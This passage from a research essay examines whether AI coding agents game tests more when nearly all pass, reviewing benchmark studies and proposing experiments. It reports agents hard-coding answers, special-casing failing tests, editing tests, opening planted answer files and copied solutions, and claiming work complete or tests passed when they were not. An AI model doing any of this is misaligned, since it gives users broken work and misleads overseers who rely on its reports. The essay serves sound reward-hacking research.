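This gap grows with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 percentage points each time the reference solution gets ten times longer. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

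A larger task isn't necessarily further from a full pass. The longest tasks have about as many visible tests as the shortest (54 and 53 on average), and agents finish close to full marks on most of them. The gap can't be larger than the visible pass rate. An agent that passes 20% of the visible tests has a gap of at most 20 points, even if it gamed every one of them. C compilers that didn't work at all had a gap of zero. So if the gap grew as agents passed more visible tests, that alone wouldn't show they were gaming more.

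Code can also pass a larger share of SpecBench's visible tests than of its held-out tests when nobody has gamed them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite. The compiler later passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of this 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The suite used during its development didn't include such programs.

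### Building only what the tests check

The most common cause of a large gap was code that handled each feature separately. On one database task, an agent's program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The program could join two tables or group results, but its grouping code couldn't use columns from a join. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, though not as deliberate. It looks more like unfinished work than gaming, because the agent passed the visible tests by writing real code for each feature.

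*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports behavior that is harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had to recreate an interactive data table as a reusable software library, and 222 tests operated a demo page that was supposed to use the library. *Building to the Test* found a genuine library in all 6 of the 18 runs in which the agents had no access to the tests, although Claude averaged only 177 passing tests and GPT-5.5 only 162.

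In the other 12 runs, the agents had access to the tests, and average scores rose to between 215 and 222. But in 10 of those runs, the agent had written some of the library's behavior directly into the demo page, leaving parts of the library missing or unused. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the library's functions with ones that did nothing, and the score stayed the same for all 12 parts they had classified as unused. One GPT-5.5 run passed all 222 tests with no library at all, and the agent still reported that the work was complete.

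If gaming means passing tests in a way that breaks the instructions, this is gaming, because the user asked for a library and nobody can reuse code that exists only inside a demo. It could instead be called narrow optimisation, since the table on the demo page works and the agents neither recognised test inputs nor changed the tests. But the behaviour doesn't always look like an oversight, as GPT-5.5 planned in one run to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

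In another run, before writing any code, Claude planned to match the test names exactly. The plan itself broke no instruction, but it shows that an agent can organize its work around the tests when all 222 are still failing. The gaming rate per step is hard to apply here, because an agent may write the behavior into the demo gradually, with no single step where gaming begins. The comparison between conditions also measures the effect of access to the tests, not of distance from passing them.

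### Hard-coding that still fails

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder where it could read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. The researchers hid some other tests from the agents. For nine problems, which they call ambiguous, the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement.

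The researchers separated hard-coding and test edits from heuristic solutions, which use a rough rule that works for many tests. In one such solution, Claude Code solved the smallest cases by brute force and printed 0 for the rest, guessing that most of those answers would be 0.

| Agent | Hard-coding or test edits, 145 other problems | Heuristics, 145 other problems | Hard-coding, 9 ambiguous problems | Heuristics, 9 ambiguous problems |
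|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0.7% | 0% | 2 | 0 |

When the agents couldn't solve one of the 145 unambiguous problems, they usually submitted an honest but wrong program. Codex did so for 31 of the 33 problems it didn't solve, Claude Code for 51 of 84, and Gemini for all 54. Comparing these results with the solved problems is partly circular, because a hard-coded answer can't count as an honest solution. Gemini did game one problem that it could solve. After a test run failed, it removed the time limit from the test script, but its final program also passed with the original script.

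Some agents took shortcuts that still failed visible tests. Claude Code submitted 33 hard-coded or heuristic solutions to the unambiguous problems, and 26 of them failed at least one visible test. ImpossibleBench counts only full passes, so it would have missed all 26. Claude's three hard-coded submissions covered only a small subset of the tests. Gabor and colleagues list two of these three as failing visible tests in their table, but they write in the text that all three did.

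The script stopped at the first failure, so it didn't show whether these submissions would have failed one test or twenty. An agent could have found out by running its program on the whole test file, but the published results don't include the number.

Hard-coding was much more common on the ambiguous problems, at 9 of 27 runs. One of these problems asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but the tests accept only one arbitrary pair for each input. A correct program could therefore fail most of the tests, as with some of Gomez's faulty checkers. If that happened here, agents often gamed tests they were far from passing, but probably because the tests were faulty. Gabor and colleagues also suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code an alternative correct answer than a wrong one.

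### Goals other than passing tests

Games and machine-learning tasks can show whether agents cheat when a goal is far away or when there is no fixed goal. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let agents play text games with access to files. Some files contained the answer or revealed a bug in the game, and the software recorded when an agent used either.

The researchers varied the difficulty of three games over five levels. They reduced the guesses allowed in Wordle, a word-guessing game, from six to two. They increased the number of disks from three to seven in Tower of Hanoi, where players move a stack of disks between pegs. For most models and games, hacks became more common as difficulty rose. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, agents gamed easier tasks more often.

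Adding disks to Tower of Hanoi makes the puzzle harder and also starts the agent further from the goal. Solving it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, so at least 7 with three disks and 127 with seven. The published rates cover whole games and don't show how many moves remained when the agent hacked. If agents hacked at the start of the game, they hacked more when they had further to go. That would be evidence against the idea that agents game tests more when they are close to passing, although honest success is also less likely in the harder game.

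Individual cases differ in how close the model was to success. In a Wordle game that allowed only two guesses, one model read the game's code and the answer file before guessing at all. In another game, Gemini 3.1 Pro knew three of the five letters and had nine possible words left, but only one guess. It decided not to exploit one bug because that would break the rules, then began looking for where the game stored the secret word. Gemini seemed close to solving the game, but having only one guess left may also have prompted the search.

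Agents that had already hacked seldom waited until they were close to winning before hacking again. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten Wordle games in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the answer file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Every new game starts with no letters known, so this looks more like a learned strategy than a response to nearly winning. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every game when the instructions gave its location, and never when they had to find it themselves.

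*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks with no pass mark. Agents wrote programs to predict numbers or categories from tables of data, and were told to get the best score they could. Each task had a shortcut that raised the public score but didn't work on new data. In one task, the same users appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up a user's earlier values instead of learning to predict.

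On average, two AI judges classified 57.1% of the submissions as reward hacking. The rate was 70.7% with 100 rows of data, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000, though it didn't fall as the dataset grew on the task with repeated users. Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make honest predictions easier. The agents had no target to reach, so nearness to a cutoff can't explain these results.

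In preliminary tests, the researchers asked agents to improve the training of a language model, sometimes setting performance targets the agents could not reach. None of the agents clearly cheated. This is weak evidence that agents cheat less when a target is far away, because the researchers tried only a few models and the task may have offered fewer tempting shortcuts.

In one of the ten categories in *CheatBench*, agents had to prove open mathematical conjectures, and in another they had to win chess or Go games from favorable positions. Eight of the nine agents cheated more often on the conjectures, where they were presumably much further from success. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 92% of the mathematics runs and 2% of the games. But cheating on a conjecture meant opening an archive with a claimed proof, while cheating in a game meant calling a game engine, so distance from success is only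 one of many differences between the categories.

The agents also cheated at very different rates within the same category of task. In software engineering, cheating meant looking for the existing fix in the project's history. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this on 68% of tasks, while GPT-6 Sol never did. In the games, DeepSeek never cheated and GPT-6 Sol did so 82% of the time. Someone comparing tasks could easily mistake such differences for an effect of how far the agents were from passing.

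In one CheatBench run, an agent cheated after repeated failure, with no sign that it was close to passing. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein that binds to a target, and a checker rejected its first seven designs. The model found a colleague's submission, wrote that it shouldn't look at it, and opened the file in its next action. It had written that everything had failed so far, so repeated failure explains this case better than a near miss does.

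*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) examines how agents behave when users repeatedly press them for a better score, using 1,326 runs from 13 agents on 34 machine-learning tasks. The public test data included the correct answers, so an agent could raise its score without improving its program. Under higher pressure, agents first did this after an average of about 4 rounds instead of about 20. Agents had done less work when they started gaming, so neither a long series of failures nor steady progress towards a goal explains the change. Clear instructions against exploiting the score cut the rate from 100% to 8.3%.

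Roth and colleagues found that telling agents in a single prompt that their existence depended on winning had little effect. Claude and Gemini even hacked less under greater stress. Repeated demands from a user may affect agents differently from one threat at the start.

### Does any study record the distance?

None of these studies reports how the gaming rate changes with the number of tests still failing. Most record only the final result or the difficulty of the task, and two have no fixed target, so they can't measure how far an agent is from passing.

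| Study | What the researchers measured | Distance from success | How the distance is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecBench | Gap between visible and held-out pass rates | About 22 to 46 of 46 tests failing before the lookup table | Guessed from an earlier version of the code |
| *Building to the Test* | Missing or unused library parts | All 222 tests failing at the start | Inferred from the task; not recorded when gaming began |
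| EvilGenie | Hard-coding, test edits and heuristics | At least one visible test failing in 26 of Claude's submissions | Recorded only as pass or fail, at the end |
| Hack-Verifiable Environments | Use of planted answers and bugs | From no guesses made to one guess left | Visible in individual cases only |
| BaitBench | Submissions that rely on a shortcut | No target in the main experiment | Not applicable |
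| CheatBench | Attempts to cheat | Seven designs rejected in one run | Number of rejections recorded, but not how close each design came |
| *Chasing the Public Score* | Round of the first exploit | No fixed target | Not applicable |

In the clear cases of agents gaming tests they are far from passing, they mostly use methods that cover a whole task at once, such as storing all the answers or taking someone else's solution. As in the payoff model, counting these methods together with other forms of gaming could hide any increase in gaming when nearly all tests pass. It is uncertain how much these methods matter in ordinary coding, since deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench.

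There is much less evidence about gaming one test at a time. Claude's hard-coded submissions in EvilGenie show that an agent may special-case a few tests and leave others failing, but there were only three such submissions, and they may have been close to passing. Agents could still be more likely to special-case or edit a test when it is the last one failing, even if they turn to lookup tables and copied solutions when most of the suite fails.

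## How could run logs show a gradient that is not there?

Logs of ordinary coding runs could show agents gaming tests mostly when nearly all tests pass, even if being close to passing doesn't affect the agents' behavior. The main reasons are that agents spend more time near the end and that the last failing tests differ from the earlier ones. Some ways of collecting and judging the logs can also create a false gradient or hide a real one.

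### More steps near the finish

Suppose an agent runs its tests 3 times while many are failing, 4 times while a few are failing, and 15 times while it struggles with the last one. After every test run, there is a 2% chance that it starts gaming, however many tests fail. A thousand such runs would produce roughly these numbers:

| | Many tests failing | A few failing | One failing |
|---|---|---|---|
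| Test runs per agent | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Opportunities to start gaming | 2,940 | 3,650 | 11,350 |
| First gaming acts | 59 | 73 | 227 |
| Rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Nearly two thirds of the first gaming acts happen with one test failing, because most of the opportunities occur then. A researcher who counted only the acts would see a steep gradient, but it disappears when the acts are divided by the opportunities. The last column has fewer than 15,000 opportunities because it excludes agents that have already gamed. So a cluster of gaming acts just short of a full pass is not suspicious in the way the cluster of exam scores at 65 was.

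The opportunities are spread across a run more unevenly in some set-ups than in others. In *FrogNano*'s training runs, about 41% of the commands that checked the code came in the last fifth of the run. When the model worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers screened for faults, the figure was about 24%.

Dividing by opportunities doesn't help if the logs mix different agents. Suppose a strong agent games at 4% of steps and a weak one at 1%, regardless of how many tests are failing. The strong agent spends 90 of its 100 steps with one test failing and 10 with twenty failing, and the weak agent does the reverse. In the combined logs, the gaming rate is 3.7% with one failing test and 1.3% with twenty, although neither agent responds to the number. This is a realistic worry because Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on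 ImpossibleBench. Mixing tasks can cause the same problem.

### The tests that are left

The last failing tests are often the hard or faulty ones. In two audits, OpenAI found that faulty tests are common even in benchmarks that researchers have used to compare the best models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems (about 82, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details, so many correct solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults. All the audited problems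 had passed an earlier screening in which three experts reviewed each one.

We can't tell from the audit how many of the other 362 problems have faulty tests. But a test that rejects correct work makes a problem harder to solve, so such tests are probably rarer among problems that models solve easily.

Some of these faults would leave an agent just short of a full pass. In one problem, the description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. OpenAI reports that models often fix the described bug but fail the tests for the other two. Other faults leave an agent much further from a full pass. In a problem from the code checker Pylint, a test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. If the agent's solution has no function with that name, Python can't load the file, and every test in it fails.

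OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, when it published this audit, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

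Those figures include overly lenient tests, which can't make a correct solution fail. Such tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the AI-assisted review and in 9.4% according to the engineers. In both reviews, roughly a quarter of the benchmark's tasks instead had tests that were too strict or descriptions that omitted requirements or misled the agent. Agents can't see the grading tests in either benchmark, so these audits show how often tests taken from real projects are faulty, not how agents respond to them.

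Faulty tests distort a gaming rate out of proportion to their number, because agents get stuck on them. Suppose 30% of tasks contain one faulty test, and an agent spends 15 steps on it after fixing everything else. In the other 70% of tasks, the agent needs only two steps to pass the last test. About 76% of the steps with one failing test then involve a faulty test. If agents game at 1% of steps when they can still make honest progress and at 10% when only a faulty test is left, the gaming rate rises from 1% with twenty failing tests to nearly 8% with one. This gradient comes entirely from the faulty tests, even though the rate is correctly calculated per step.

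### When the test is probably wrong

A failing test is also more likely to be wrong when everything else passes. Suppose that, before running the suite of 40 tests, an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its code has one remaining bug that fails one test, and a 5% chance that the code is right and one test is faulty. If 39 tests pass and one fails, the chance that the test is at fault is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.10} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

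When twenty tests fail, unfinished code is a much better explanation than a fault in the tests. A single fault in the tests can make twenty of them fail, as in the Pylint example, but if the agent thinks unfinished code is 90 times as likely, it should put the chance that the tests are to blame at about 1%.

Each failed repair makes it more likely that the test itself is wrong. If an honest attempt would fix a real bug half the time, the chance that the test is at fault rises from one third to one half after one failed attempt, and to 80% after three. An agent that reasons well should therefore be quicker to question a test when it is the only one failing, and quicker still after several failed attempts to satisfy it. Counting every logged test edit as gaming would make this sensible behavior look as if agents game tests more when nearly all tests pass and more again after repeated failures.

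Under *FrogNano*'s rubric, the judge separates some repairs from gaming by checking whether the project's official fix would also pass the edited test. In one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the official fix removes an error that a function used to raise, so an agent that changes the test to expect a value instead of the error is updating it correctly. Deleting the assertion, or making it accept wrong results as well, would count as weakening the test. The rule doesn't settle every case, because an agent's solution can be reasonable but different from the official one. About five of the judgments were borderline.

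The official fix also can't show what the agent had permission to do or whether it told the user. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe three runs in which this matters:

- A user said that the test files were already taken care of and didn't need changes. The agent changed one anyway, including its expected results, and didn't explain why it had departed from the instruction.
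- Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that an existing test conflicted with the behavior the user had asked for. It followed the request and reported that one test still failed.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to make a version field default to "1.0". Existing tests failed because they expected it to be empty, so the agent removed the default. Its summary mentioned this but also claimed that it had verified all the requirements.

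The second and third agents both faced a conflict between the request and an old test. Only Sonnet's change is gaming in the sense used here, because it broke the specification to make tests pass. Opus left the test failing and disclosed it, but one of the two AI judges classified its run as unearned. Luo and colleagues kept that label while noting the disagreement. A study that reused their labels would count this openly reported near miss against the agent.

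### Audits that leave out failed runs

Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs across 29 combinations of model and benchmark. They wanted to know how many passes were unearned, so they didn't need failed runs. But excluding failed runs is a serious problem when studying whether agents game tests more when nearly all of them pass, because gaming is more likely to fail when an agent is far from passing every test.

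If a detected special case fails the run, then under the payoff model's illustrative numbers, 100 attempts to special-case one failing test would leave 90 passing runs for an audit to find, while 100 attempts to special-case twenty failing tests would leave only 12. Real agents also fail in this way, as Claude Code did with most of its shortcuts in EvilGenie.

In one run in the audit, GPT-5.5 had to write a program that reproduced an image, and needed a similarity score of 0.99. After comparing its output with the reference image, it added a special case that altered the pixels in parts of one row, which raised the score from 0.988 to 0.994. If a similar trick had raised the score from 0.60 to 0.70, the run would have failed and Luo and colleagues would not have examined it.

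Leaving out failures can also push the estimates in the opposite direction. On matched tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found confirmed violations in 73% of the tasks that Claude Fable 5 passed and 11% of those that Claude Fable 5.1 passed. Most violations in the audit involved copying a solution from the project's history, not gaming tests. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those. When the newer model didn't cheat on these tasks, it mostly failed them, so those runs were left out of the comparison. This selection explains only about 7 points of the 62-point fall, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the tasks that both models passed. But it can make gaming look especially common on tasks that honest agents usually fail, because few honest runs remain in the comparison.

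*TestJack* also audits only passes, leaving 4,375 of its 8,862 runs unchecked. It found that 34.4% of the 4,487 passing runs violated the task's requirements, a share that includes honest oversights as well as gaming. In one clear case of gaming, a test required compressed data to be shorter than before but never tried to decompress it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's program cut off the last byte.

FrogNano's rubric avoids this problem by marking gaming as "present" if the agent did it and "effective" if it could plausibly have changed the score. When an agent weakens a test that the grading program later replaces, the gaming is present but not effective. According to the instructions for the AI judge, some hacks scored zero. A study of near misses needs to include every case in which gaming is present, including those in failed runs.

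The FrogNano paper gives inconsistent totals. It reports attempted gaming in 2.5% of runs in one place and 3.07% in another, while its count of 31 confirmed cases in 2,499 runs comes to 1.2%. It also reports that no attempt was effective, but an appendix presents one as confirmed effective. These inconsistencies matter little for the distinction, but they make the published rate hard to use.

### Small hacks may be harder to find

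A single special case can be one line in a large change, which makes it easier to overlook than a replaced test suite. If judges miss small hacks more often, and agents use them mostly when few tests are failing, the measured rate of gaming will be too low near a full pass. For example, the true rate might be 4% of steps with one failing test and 2% with twenty. If judges catch 45% of the gaming in the first group and 90% in the second, the measured rate is 1.8% in both, which hides the real gradient.

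Small hacks can be ambiguous even to a careful reader. FrogNano's rubric includes the example of a fix that sends matrices with five or more rows to a different method, when the reported bug appears at exactly five rows. That looks like special-casing, but programmers also write legitimate conditions for particular sizes or platforms. Under the rubric, the judge should answer "unclear" when the evidence is ambiguous, and an unclear answer doesn't count as gaming. Luo and colleagues similarly treat a pass as legitimate unless a judge finds evidence against it. They labelled the image program's pixel correction "low confidence", so it isn't among their confirmed violations. These rules sensibly guard against false accusations, but they probably exclude more small hacks than large ones.

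Published tests of AI judges don't show how large this effect is, because nobody has compared detection rates for runs at different distances from passing every test. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested how well models find reward hacks in TRACE, a set of coding runs. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score, which penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, of 45% when given one run at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Models did worse on hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than on hacks visible in the form of the code. AI reviewers also missed many of the gamed runs on ImpossibleBench.

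Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Two authors on Luo's paper independently labelled the same 39 runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34. The same person was stricter in all five of the others. The AI judges agreed with the two people in all 31 runs where both gave the same detailed label, but those were presumably the easier runs.

Detection can also create a false gradient. A judge that follows *TestJack* in treating earlier failures as a sign of intent would find gaming more easily after many failed attempts at the last test. To avoid this, researchers could hide the test results from the judge. They could also plant known hacks in real runs at different distances from a full pass, measure the share the judge finds, and divide the measured gaming rate by that share. In the example above, dividing the measured 1.8% by the 45% detection rate gives the true 4%.

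### A regression on existing logs

Researchers could correct for several of these errors at once with a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event depends on several factors. They would turn each run into a table with one row for every point at which the agent has seen test results and can act on them. The calendar library from the first section might produce these rows, with the step counts invented for illustration:

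| Tests failing (k) | Failed attempts so far | Steps used | Does the agent game next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 12 | No |
| 5 | 4 | 31 | No |
| 1 | 9 | 64 | No |
| 5 | 10 | 70 | No |
| 1 | 11 | 77 | Yes |

The full table would also have a row for each of the other attempts. A run stops adding rows after its first gaming act, and a run that never games adds rows until it ends, whether or not it passes. This accounts for both the opportunities and the missing failures.

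If h is the chance that the agent games next, F is the number of failed attempts and s is the number of steps used, one simple version of the model is

$$\log\frac{h}{1-h} = a_{\text{task}} + b_{\text{agent}} + \beta \log_2 k + \gamma F + \delta s.$$

The task and agent terms allow for gaming being more common on some tasks and among some agents. The other three coefficients show how the odds of gaming change with remaining failures, accumulated failures and time. A near-miss gradient would make β negative. If β were −0.3, each halving of k would multiply the odds of gaming by about 1.35. An agent with a 1% chance of gaming when twenty tests are failing would then have about a 3.6% chance when one is failing, after the same number of failed attempts and steps. If accumulated failures explain the whole apparent gradient, β should be near zero and γ positive.

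The logarithm is suitable only if the effect grows smoothly. If gaming jumps only at the last failing test, researchers would do better to estimate separate effects for one failure, two to five failures, and so on. They should also fit separate models for special-casing, test editing and harness tampering, since under the payoff model these could change with k differently.

The most important data are the test results at every step. Agents often run only part of a suite, so the last output in the log may be misleading. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the full suite and recognised that it had caused a failure. It then ran a narrower set of tests that skipped the failing one, and announced that the tests had passed. A program reading only the latest output would record no remaining failures. If the log includes each version of the code, researchers can run the full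 suite on every version to find the true k, and record separately what the agent had seen.

They also need the step at which gaming began. FrogNano's judge already attaches a step number to each piece of evidence. Finally, they need the agent's instructions and its messages to the user, to separate gaming from repairs. Ideally, they would also have an independent check of whether each remaining test is sound.

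No published set of runs looks ideal. FrogNano's 31 confirmed cases are too few to compare across hundreds of tasks, and the agents couldn't see the tests that graded them. Agents in ImpossibleBench see their test results and often game the SWE-bench tasks, but many of their steps probably happen when only one test is still failing. SWE-Marathon's large projects should give a much wider range of k. Agents took a suspicious action in about 180 of its 1,300 runs, though these come from only 20 projects.

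TRACE has 517 labelled runs, 268 of them with hacks, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these runs from a list of hack types, and its instructions encouraged it to make each hack emerge gradually. A regression on them would therefore mostly measure where in each run Claude placed the hack. Three software engineers checked the runs and rated them highly for realism, but the timing of the hacks could still be unrealistic. Deshpande and colleagues built the set to test detectors, and it could help to show whether detectors miss small hacks more often than large ones.

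### What the regression can't fix

A term for each task can't account for differences between the last failing test and the first ones the agent fixed. With enough runs of the same task, researchers could compare steps at which a particular test is still failing. If one agent has only the February 1900 test left and another has that test and ten others, a difference in how often they game tests is less likely to come from the 1900 test. But the second agent's code may still be worse in ways the log doesn't record.

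The model also can't separate β from γ unless some runs have setbacks, like the one in the fourth row of the table, or get down to one failing test quickly.

Agents that are prone to gaming also leave the data early, which can hide a gradient. If half of all runs have a 6% chance of gaming at each step and the other half have a 1% chance, the average rate starts at 3.5%. After 22 steps, it falls to about 2.2% even if k has no effect, because most of the runs still going are from the 1% group. Terms for the agent and task remove some of this difference, but two runs of the same agent on the same task can also differ, for instance because one has chosen a worse approach.

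An agent may also decide to game the tests long before it does so. If it plans at step 20 to special-case whatever is still failing at the end, the log will show the special-casing at step 80, when one test is left. Randomly assigning the number of failing tests would remove the systematic differences between runs that reach a near miss and runs that don't, but researchers would still have to find out when the agent decided to game the tests.

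## Which experiments would settle it?

An experimenter can choose how many tests fail before an agent starts work. Six experiments could use this to check whether agents game tests more when nearly all tests pass. All six are proposals, but many of their parts come from published studies.

The main outcome in every experiment is whether the agent games at least one test before the run ends and, if so, at which step. The rival explanations are again that failures have accumulated, that the remaining tests are hard or faulty, or that there is no effect.

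### Change the number of impossible tests

The agent starts with a suite of 40 tests and code that already meets its specification. The experimenter randomly assigns whether 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the tests contradict the specification, so the pass rate starts between 60% and 97.5% and no honest change can raise it. The specification, the code, the suite size, the instructions and the number of times the agent may run the suite stay the same.

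If agents game tests more when nearly all tests pass, they should do so most with one impossible test and least with sixteen. The other hypotheses predict no difference between the groups, because agents in every group fail equally often and the leftover tests are always faulty.

More impossible tests also mean more chances to game. If an agent has a 5% chance of gaming each one, independently, it games at least one in 5% of runs with one impossible test and 56% of runs with sixteen. This could hide a tendency to game more when fewer tests fail, so it would be convincing if the share of runs with gaming still fell from one impossible test to sixteen. Researchers could instead measure gaming on a single test that is impossible in every group, but that has the opposite bias. An agent that picks one failing test at random to game will pick that test less often when fifteen others are failing.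 It would be best to report both measures.

An agent could also reasonably take sixteen wrong tests as evidence that the written specification is out of date, for example if all of them number the months from zero. Each wrong test should therefore contradict a different, explicit sentence in the specification. Even then, sixteen contradictions may make the whole suite look broken. *CheatBench* uses tasks that appear achievable because agents may otherwise treat the assignment as broken and try to repair it.

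### Change the size of the suite

Here the agent again starts with correct code, but exactly one test is impossible. The experimenter randomly assigns a suite of 2, 8, 40 or 200 tests, so 50%, 87.5%, 97.5% or 99.5% of the tests pass at the start. The code, the impossible test and the number of remaining failures stay the same.

If agents respond to the pass fraction, they should game more in larger suites. Suite size should make no difference if they respond to the number of failures left, or if accumulated failures drive gaming instead. Either result fits some version of the near-miss gradient, so this experiment can show which version is right but can't refute both.

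The leftover-test hypothesis is harder to rule out, because an agent that sees 199 passes has better reason than an agent that sees one to think the code is right and the failing test is wrong. To reduce this difference, experimenters could tell every agent in the prompt that a reviewer has checked the code against the specification. The impossible test should also be in its own file, so that agents with 200 tests don't take longer to find it.

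### Change only the test report

In this experiment, the agent starts every run with the same correct code and the same suite of 40 tests, one of which is impossible to pass. Runs differ only in the test report, which is assigned at random. One version shows only the first failure, and the other also shows that the remaining 39 tests passed. The near-miss gradient predicts more gaming with the second version, while all the rival explanations predict no difference.

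The agent must not be able to find the number of passing tests another way. It could run the suite through a tool and receive a copy of only the failing test. A further variation would group the 39 valid checks into three larger tests, so that the report could accurately show either "3 passed" or "39 passed" for the same code. As with suite size, telling every agent that the code is correct would help separate the effect of being close to a full pass from the effect of trusting the code more.

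### Combine remaining failures with a history of failure

The agent starts with correct code, either one or eight impossible tests, and a record of 0, 5 or 15 failed attempts in its prompt. The experimenter assigns the six combinations at random. Prompt length and remaining budget stay the same, so the experimenter pads shorter histories with routine, successful work.

If nearness matters, agents should game more with one failing test than with eight after the same number of earlier failures. If accumulated failures matter, agents should game more after fifteen failures than after none, whether one test is failing or eight. Both effects could exist, and earlier failures could increase gaming more when only one test is failing. The leftover-test and no-effect hypotheses predict the same rate in all six groups.

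The failures should come without the criticism that Ozer and Nti added. Most of the increase may come early, since Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that task badness levelled off after about ten reported failures.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started agents partway through a job by cutting 100 real coding sessions at a natural break and having three models continue from the same points. To study the effect of failure, researchers could record a model's own failed attempts under a strict prompt that suppresses gaming, then switch to the ordinary prompt at the cut. Without the strict prompt, models that game early would never produce a history of fifteen honest failures.

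### Move the cutoff

An experiment could randomly assign an agent one of two cutoffs for having its code accepted: passing 90% of a project's 40 tests, which is 36, or the usual 100%. The agent would start with correct code that passes 31, 35 or 39 tests, and the failing tests would all be impossible to pass honestly. The code and instructions would otherwise be the same.

| Tests passing | Passes needed for a 100% cutoff | Passes needed for a 90% cutoff |
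|---|---|---|
| 31 | 9 | 5 |
| 35 | 5 | 1 |
| 39 | 1 | Already accepted |

The most useful comparison is at 35 passes, where the code, the test results and the faulty tests are identical under both cutoffs. If agents game tests more when they are close to the goal, they should do so more under the 90% cutoff, where they are one pass short instead of five. The rival explanations predict no difference.

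If an agent games tests out of habit, changing the cutoff might not change when it does so. An agent that learned in training to special-case the last failing test may do so at 39 passes even when the project would already accept the code. Gaming the test in that case would be good evidence of a habit, since the agent would gain nothing from it.

### Train models under different rewards

The last experiment varies the reward used in training. Researchers start several copies of a small model from the same checkpoint and randomly assign each an all-or-nothing or a partial-credit reward, keeping the training tasks, number of steps and opportunities to game the tests the same. They then repeat the experiment with 1 to 16 impossible tests on these copies and on one that had no reinforcement learning.

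If all-or-nothing rewards make agents game tests more when nearly all tests pass, the effect should be stronger in models trained with those rewards than in models trained without them. If the effect already exists before reinforcement learning, that would instead point to imitation of human text. Under the rival explanations, neither group of models would show the effect.

For a sense of scale, Hu and colleagues trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps on 1,461 programming tasks. They based the reward on an evaluator that the models could exploit, and used a stricter one only to check the results. A near-miss study would also need to let the model see its test results and try again during training, so that it could learn to respond to them.

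*RefineRL* (2026), a paper on training models for programming contests, compares three rewards that would suit this experiment. They depend on s, the share of tests passed before the first failure. The first reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, the second is s, and the third is s². In a suite of 40, passing the last test after the other 39 raises these rewards by 1, 0.025 and about 0.049 respectively, so the squared reward could serve as a middle condition. A near-miss study should count all the passing tests, however, because stopping at the first failure makes the reward depend on the order of the tests.

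*Agnostics* (2025) reports giving a Qwen model a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The model learned to collect this small reward, sometimes with a program that only printed "0". An experiment that gives partial credit should therefore give none for tests that such a program can pass.

Researchers should also count failed attempts to game the tests. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 answers from a model trained with partial credit and found hacking in 60, mostly hard-coding of sample answers. Of those 60, 59 failed all the hidden tests.

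The number of training runs matters more than the number of test episodes, because runs with the same settings can end differently, as Wong and colleagues' runs did. Ten thousand episodes from one trained model would still measure the outcome of only one training run.

### A worked example

The natural first experiment is the one with 1 to 16 impossible tests. It could use 100 small Python libraries, each with a written specification, a correct implementation and 40 separate tests. For each library, the researchers would prepare 16 wrong expected values and randomly choose which to use in each run. They would discard any altered test that the correct code passed, as Zhong and colleagues did for their SWE-bench tasks.

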